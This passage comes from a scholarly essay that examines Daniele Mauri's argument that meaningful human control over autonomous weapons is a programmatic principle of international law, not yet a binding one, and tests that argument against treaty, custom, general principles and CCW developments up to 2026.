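Mauri answers that "humanity" can mean either belonging to humankind or behaving humanely. Hitler was human but not humane, and a machine might be humane without being human. Anderson and his co-authors rely on the second sense, and Mauri grants that a machine could be as humane as people, or more so. He objects that they leave out the first sense, and so never ask whether it matters that the one applying force is not human.

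The distinction shows that their reply is incomplete, but not that the law protects humanity in the first sense. Much of the history in the 2020 article fits their reading better. For example, the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned small explosive bullets because they caused worse injuries than other bullets that disabled a soldier just as well. The rules that protect civilians and the wounded are also about what happens to the victim, and none of these rules depends on whether a person or a machine fires.

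Mauri can derive a duty of human deliberation from these rules only if dignity has legal content of its own, and he concedes that this content is not yet clear. In his thesis, he calls humanity and dignity probably the least defined notions in international law, and describes the argument based on them as the most principled but least developed one against the weapons. In 2020, he acknowledged that a principle whose meaning changes with history can be applied arbitrarily. He thought serious discussion among states about the values at stake could overcome this problem, but a hope about future talks does not supply the missing content. He had introduced the thesis's closing argument, about algorithms and dignity, as "more an hypothesis for further research than an actual answer".

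## Whether the requirement is already binding

In the introduction to his 2019 thesis, Mauri hypothesizes that if humanity and dignity already require a human decision behind every use of force against a person, a treaty banning weapons that act without one would be "declarative, and not constitutive". It would write down a prohibition that already exists. In the fourth chapter, he examines whether narrow control is treaty law, custom or a general principle. He concludes that it is not yet any of these, so for now a treaty would have to create the prohibition.

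The difference matters most for governments that refuse to sign. They can go on using the weapon that monitors the road for mine-layers if a treaty creates the prohibition, but not if it only declares what general international law already forbids. The difference also affects past killings. Suppose the weapon killed the man with the mine before the treaty came into force, without breaking any targeting rule. His family could argue that the state had acted unlawfully if the treaty declared existing law, but they would have no case if it created the prohibition, since treaties do not normally apply to earlier events.

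### Treaty and custom

None of the treaties on armed conflict and human rights that Mauri examines mentions meaningful human control. The phrase is much newer than most of them, and it was rare even in the official papers of the debate on autonomous weapons. Thilo Marauhn, a scholar of international law whom Mauri cites, found it once in the report of the CCW states' 2013 meeting, twice in the programme for the 2015 expert meeting and once in the chair's letter about the 2016 one. A treaty can impose a duty without naming it, but Mauri had already looked for this duty in the targeting rules and the right to life and had not found it.

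A customary rule can bind states without being written down. To identify one, Mauri uses the test from the International Court of Justice's 1969 judgment in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases. The test is met when states follow a settled practice in a way that shows they believe the law requires it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*, and it separates law from habit and courtesy. For instance, states greet visiting presidents with a guard of honour, but no government thinks the law requires this.

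Past military practice is poor evidence that armies believed the law required human control of weapons. Until recently a person nearly always fired the weapon, which might make the practice seem easier to prove than the belief, but armies had little choice.

Mauri concentrates on the belief, which he finds missing because states that accept the same words disagree about the duty. Russia told the expert group that it did not doubt the need for human control over the machine, but it opposed any new document on the weapons, binding or not. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted all weapons to stay under direct human control and supervision at all times. Counting both statements as support for one duty would mean treating Russia as having accepted what it was trying to prevent. Even states with similar policies used the idea differently. In 2014 Switzerland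 thought it might offer a way forward in the debate, whereas Norway wanted to base a standard on the control that armies already exercised. Mauri predicted that states would abandon the phrase as soon as it had to work as a rule.

Some evidence does support a binding requirement. In November 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors compliance with the African human rights charter, issued General Comment No. 3 on the right to life. Under paragraph 35, any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". As far as Mauri knew, no general comment on a human rights treaty had used the phrase before. General comments do not bind states, but courts and lawyers use them to interpret treaties, and the comments can help show that customary law is changing.

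Mauri still doubts that the comment proves much about existing law, because it is a single reference in a non-binding document. The Commission also neither defined the phrase nor cited a source for it, so nobody can tell whether it meant narrow or broad control. Finally, the paragraph ends by requiring new technologies to follow "the established rules of international law", which he thinks greatly weakens the innovation. This last reason is weak, because a body can add a requirement and also remind states to obey the existing ones. The missing definition is a stronger reason for doubt. Even Christof Heyns, one of the fiercest critics of the weapons, quoted the comment and then admitted that there was still great uncertainty about what the concept entailed.

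The European Parliament used the phrase "meaningful human control" three times in a resolution of 12 September 2018, again without defining it. It wanted the EU's members to agree on a common position before the CCW states met that November, and to work towards negotiations on a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons. A Belgian parliamentary resolution of June 2018 urged the federal government to support a ban on these weapons and on armed drones. National parliaments are organs of the state, so their acts can count towards customary international law. Mauri leaves open whether a practice was emerging, but he questions whether one can form around a concept that nobody defines.

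Both parliaments also called for a prohibition instead of citing an existing one, so their resolutions are weak evidence that anyone believed a duty already existed. The parliaments may still have thought the weapons unlawful, since a government may want a treaty to clarify or enforce a duty it already has.

### A principle nobody wrote down

General principles depend less on practice, and Mauri thinks human control fits this category best. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists "general principles of law recognized by civilized nations" among the sources the court applies. Lawyers look for these principles in the international legal order itself and in rules that national legal systems share, such as the rule that nobody may judge his own case, but Mauri sets national law aside.

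He also adopts the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which are all-or-nothing, and principles, which incline a decision one way or the other. Treating narrow control as a principle is odd. A duty to have a human deliberate on every use of force against a person sounds like a rule, because a state either does this or does not. If it is only a principle, a government could presumably argue that military need outweighed it in a particular case.

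Peter Asaro's idea is that the law has always assumed human control. On one version of it, a lawyer could infer the principle of human control from the existing rules because they all presuppose it. This has some plausibility, since few constitutions that provide for judges specify that a judge must be human, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the government may appoint a computer.

Because Mauri found no requirement of meaningful human control in the rules on force, he calls it a "rhetorical artifice" to claim that the rules imply one. The people who wrote the targeting rules certainly had human soldiers in mind, but that alone doesn't prohibit machines from making targeting decisions. To derive a ban from it, a lawyer must also assume that only humans may make these decisions, which is the point in dispute.

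Mauri finds it more promising to treat human control as one of the legal order's "axiomatic premises", a term he takes from the jurist Christian Tomuschat. Lawyers treat such premises, which include the sovereign equality of states and the duty to keep agreements, as the basis for narrower rules rather than deriving them from those rules. Some scholars now add human life and dignity to the list. This approach lets Mauri argue that human control protects a value on which the whole legal order rests, so he does not have to show that the targeting rules implicitly require it.

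Most versions of the theory also require the international community to have recognised the principle, and Mauri keeps this condition. He counts non-governmental organisations and individuals as part of that community, which should make recognition easier to show, since campaigners did much to spread the demand for human control. But some members of the community mean narrow control and others broad control, and he thinks that using the same phrase does not mean they have recognised the same principle.

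Everybody probably accepts at least broad control, because anyone who insists on narrow control will also want people to design, test and deploy the weapon responsibly. But this shared minimum doesn't help Mauri, who needs recognition of narrow control.

Mauri also considers a theory that general principles act as a permanent "converter" of moral imperatives into legal standards. Legal positivists, who trace law to what states have agreed or done, not to its moral merit, would object. Even if they accepted the theory, he thinks the conversion could not begin yet, because it is still unclear in the debate why autonomous killing is immoral.

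There seems to be a shorter way to show that the requirement is already binding. Mauri believes that the principles of humanity and dignity already have legal force. If they bind states now and require human deliberation, then states do not have to recognize a requirement of human control separately, just as a state that has accepted a ban on poison does not have to accept it again for each new poison. This is the hypothesis of the introduction, and it would make a ban on autonomous weapons declaratory, meaning that the ban would state existing law rather than create new law.

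Mauri stops short of concluding that the requirement is already binding because he takes the dispute over meaningful human control as a sign that states have not worked out what humanity and dignity demand. At the end of his chapter on human rights, he describes appeals to a vague notion of dignity as "optative", meaning that they express a wish about the law instead of describing it. An argument from humanity therefore still has to show that states accept that humanity requires such control.

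### A principle for future law

Mauri concludes that human control is, for now, a "programmatic" principle, which guides the making of new law but is not binding. He takes the category from the legal scholars Riccardo Pisillo Mazzeschi and Alessandra Viviani, who place sustainable development and the "polluter pays" principle in it. A government that ignored such a principle would face criticism but would not break the law. Mauri thinks human control could become binding once states, campaigners and the public have worked out which values it should serve.

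This label seems to add little to the observation that many people want a law. The disagreement that keeps human control from binding states also makes it a poor guide for drafting treaties. A treaty requiring a human to deliberate on each attack would carry out the programme, but so would one requiring only reliable software and a trained commander.

Mauri supports his verdict by pointing to how opponents of the weapons argue. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with making the case for control over individual attacks as a legal requirement. Mauri notes that at the 2014 Geneva meeting the organisation described the requirement as implicit in existing law, then asked states to negotiate a treaty to establish it. Thompson Chengeta writes of an "emerging notion", and Heyns wanted "a new legal norm". Mauri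 infers that even these critics do not consider existing law sufficient. This inference is fair to Heyns, but less so to Article 36, because states often write down duties they already have. In the Genocide Convention of 1948, for example, they confirmed that genocide was a crime under international law and undertook to prevent and punish it.

Rebecca Crootof and Marauhn doubt that human control should become a separate legal rule. Crootof sees it as, at most, a supplement to existing obligations such as the targeting rules. She would reject any definition that put human control first even when this increased the danger to soldiers and civilians. Marauhn considers the phrase a political driver of the Geneva talks and would have lawyers rely on the largely undisputed rules of humanitarian law. The report of the 2015 expert meeting also contains a warning that a legal test of meaningful human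 control could make targeting law ambiguous and so undermine it.

The charge of ambiguity, like France's complaint in 2015, counts against the phrase "meaningful human control" more than against narrow control. Crootof's objection about risk does apply to narrow control, as does Margulies's point about human error. In effect, neither the phrase, which nearly everyone accepts, nor a definite duty, which many states reject, can pass Mauri's test of recognition.

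### Mauri's writings since the thesis

According to the publisher's description of his 2022 book, the choice is between some form of regulation and a total ban, and the book offers "normative solutions" for how humans and machines interact. The description does not include Mauri's own answer. The last chapter is titled "Building the bridge to the future", which suggests proposals for new law. In an endorsement of the book, the Italian jurist Edoardo Greppi calls dignity a "compass". The word suits a principle that guides lawmakers, but it could also describe one that guides judges in applying existing law. None of this establishes whether Mauri still considered human control merely programmatic in 2022.

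Two years later, Mauri (2024) applied the idea to real systems in *Numeri, persone, umanità* ("numbers, people, humanity"), which examines the software that helped the Israeli army choose targets in its war against Hamas, including Gospel and Lavender. According to the press investigation he relies on, operators had about 20 seconds to select an eligible target, and the systems were wrong in around 10 per cent of cases. He questions whether the operators kept meaningful human control. He argues that the software is inconsistent with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and with the principle of humanity, but he does not conclude that it is unlawful in itself.

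This is compatible with the thesis, since Mauri bases his objection on established rules and principles, not on a separate duty of human control. In 2019 he wanted states and civil society to clarify the values at stake, whereas in 2024 he suggests that international and national judges might usefully rediscover the content of humanity. A judge who did so would be applying existing law, and might declare what it requires without waiting for diplomats to agree. But the content of humanity would still be unsettled, and the judge would have to explain why one reading of it binds a government that has never accepted that reading.

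Mauri's most recent article on the subject, *Attacco armato non intenzionale e legittima difesa putativa al tempo dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), covers the rules on when a state may go to war, which the thesis had left aside. He considers a state that wrongly believes it is under attack because of an automated warning system, and argues that an "armed attack" in the legal sense requires hostile intent. He mentions split-second decisions "virtually lacking any meaningful human control" to describe how such systems work, but he bases his argument on intention rather than on any duty to keep a human in charge.

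### The same test in 2026

Mauri's test can now be applied to more evidence. When the CCW expert group adopted its report by consensus in September 2026, Russia and the United States joined in asking for "control and human judgment" over autonomous weapons. The agreed phrase omits "meaningful", so Mauri was at least partly right to predict that states would drop the formula once it had to work as a rule. They kept "control", however, and a text adopted by governments that disagree so sharply is better evidence of recognition than the scattered statements he had to use in 2019.

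The consensus text is still not evidence for narrow control, because it treats control and judgment as a means of obeying the targeting rules, whereas Mauri's argument requires a duty that applies even when the weapon obeys all of them. Türkiye and Russia also read the control requirement in ways that leave each state a good deal of choice, so the text cannot show that they believe they have a stricter duty. Scholars had not settled the meaning of meaningful human control either. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024), a chapter in a handbook on warfare and artificial intelligence, still described the concept as "relatively indeterminate" and in need of clarification if it was to support existing law.

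In 2019 Mauri could attribute the requirement's lack of recognition to confusion about what human control meant. By September 2026 governments had a fairly concrete version to consider, the provision on human review of AI-identified targets, and they deleted it. But under a consensus procedure, a few determined governments can get a sentence deleted even if most others would have kept it. The deletion therefore proves that some governments resisted the provision, but not that governments generally believe the weapons are lawful.

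The number of states that want a treaty has grown. Mauri's 2020 article listed thirty that called for a ban, and more than 120 now support a binding instrument of some kind. These figures are not directly comparable, because a state can want a treaty that restricts autonomous weapons without banning them, or one that requires only broad control. A call for a treaty also doesn't show whether a government thinks the treaty would declare existing law or change it. A government's position would support narrow control as existing law only if the government maintained that it is already illegal to kill a lawful target when no human has deliberated on the attack.

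Mauri's condition of recognition has some support from the International Law Commission, the UN body of experts that helps codify international law. Under draft conclusions it provisionally adopted in 2023, to establish a principle formed within the international legal system, a lawyer must show that the community of nations has recognised it as "intrinsic" to that system. The draft does not rule out other principles formed within the system that don't meet this test. But the phrase "community of nations" seems to give campaigners less weight than Mauri does, and it is hard to show that a requirement is "intrinsic" while states are still negotiating it.

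In November 2026 the CCW's Review Conference extended the work on autonomous weapons to 2028 and left open whether the elements agreed in September would have legal force. Even if states made them binding as they stand, broad control would probably satisfy them.
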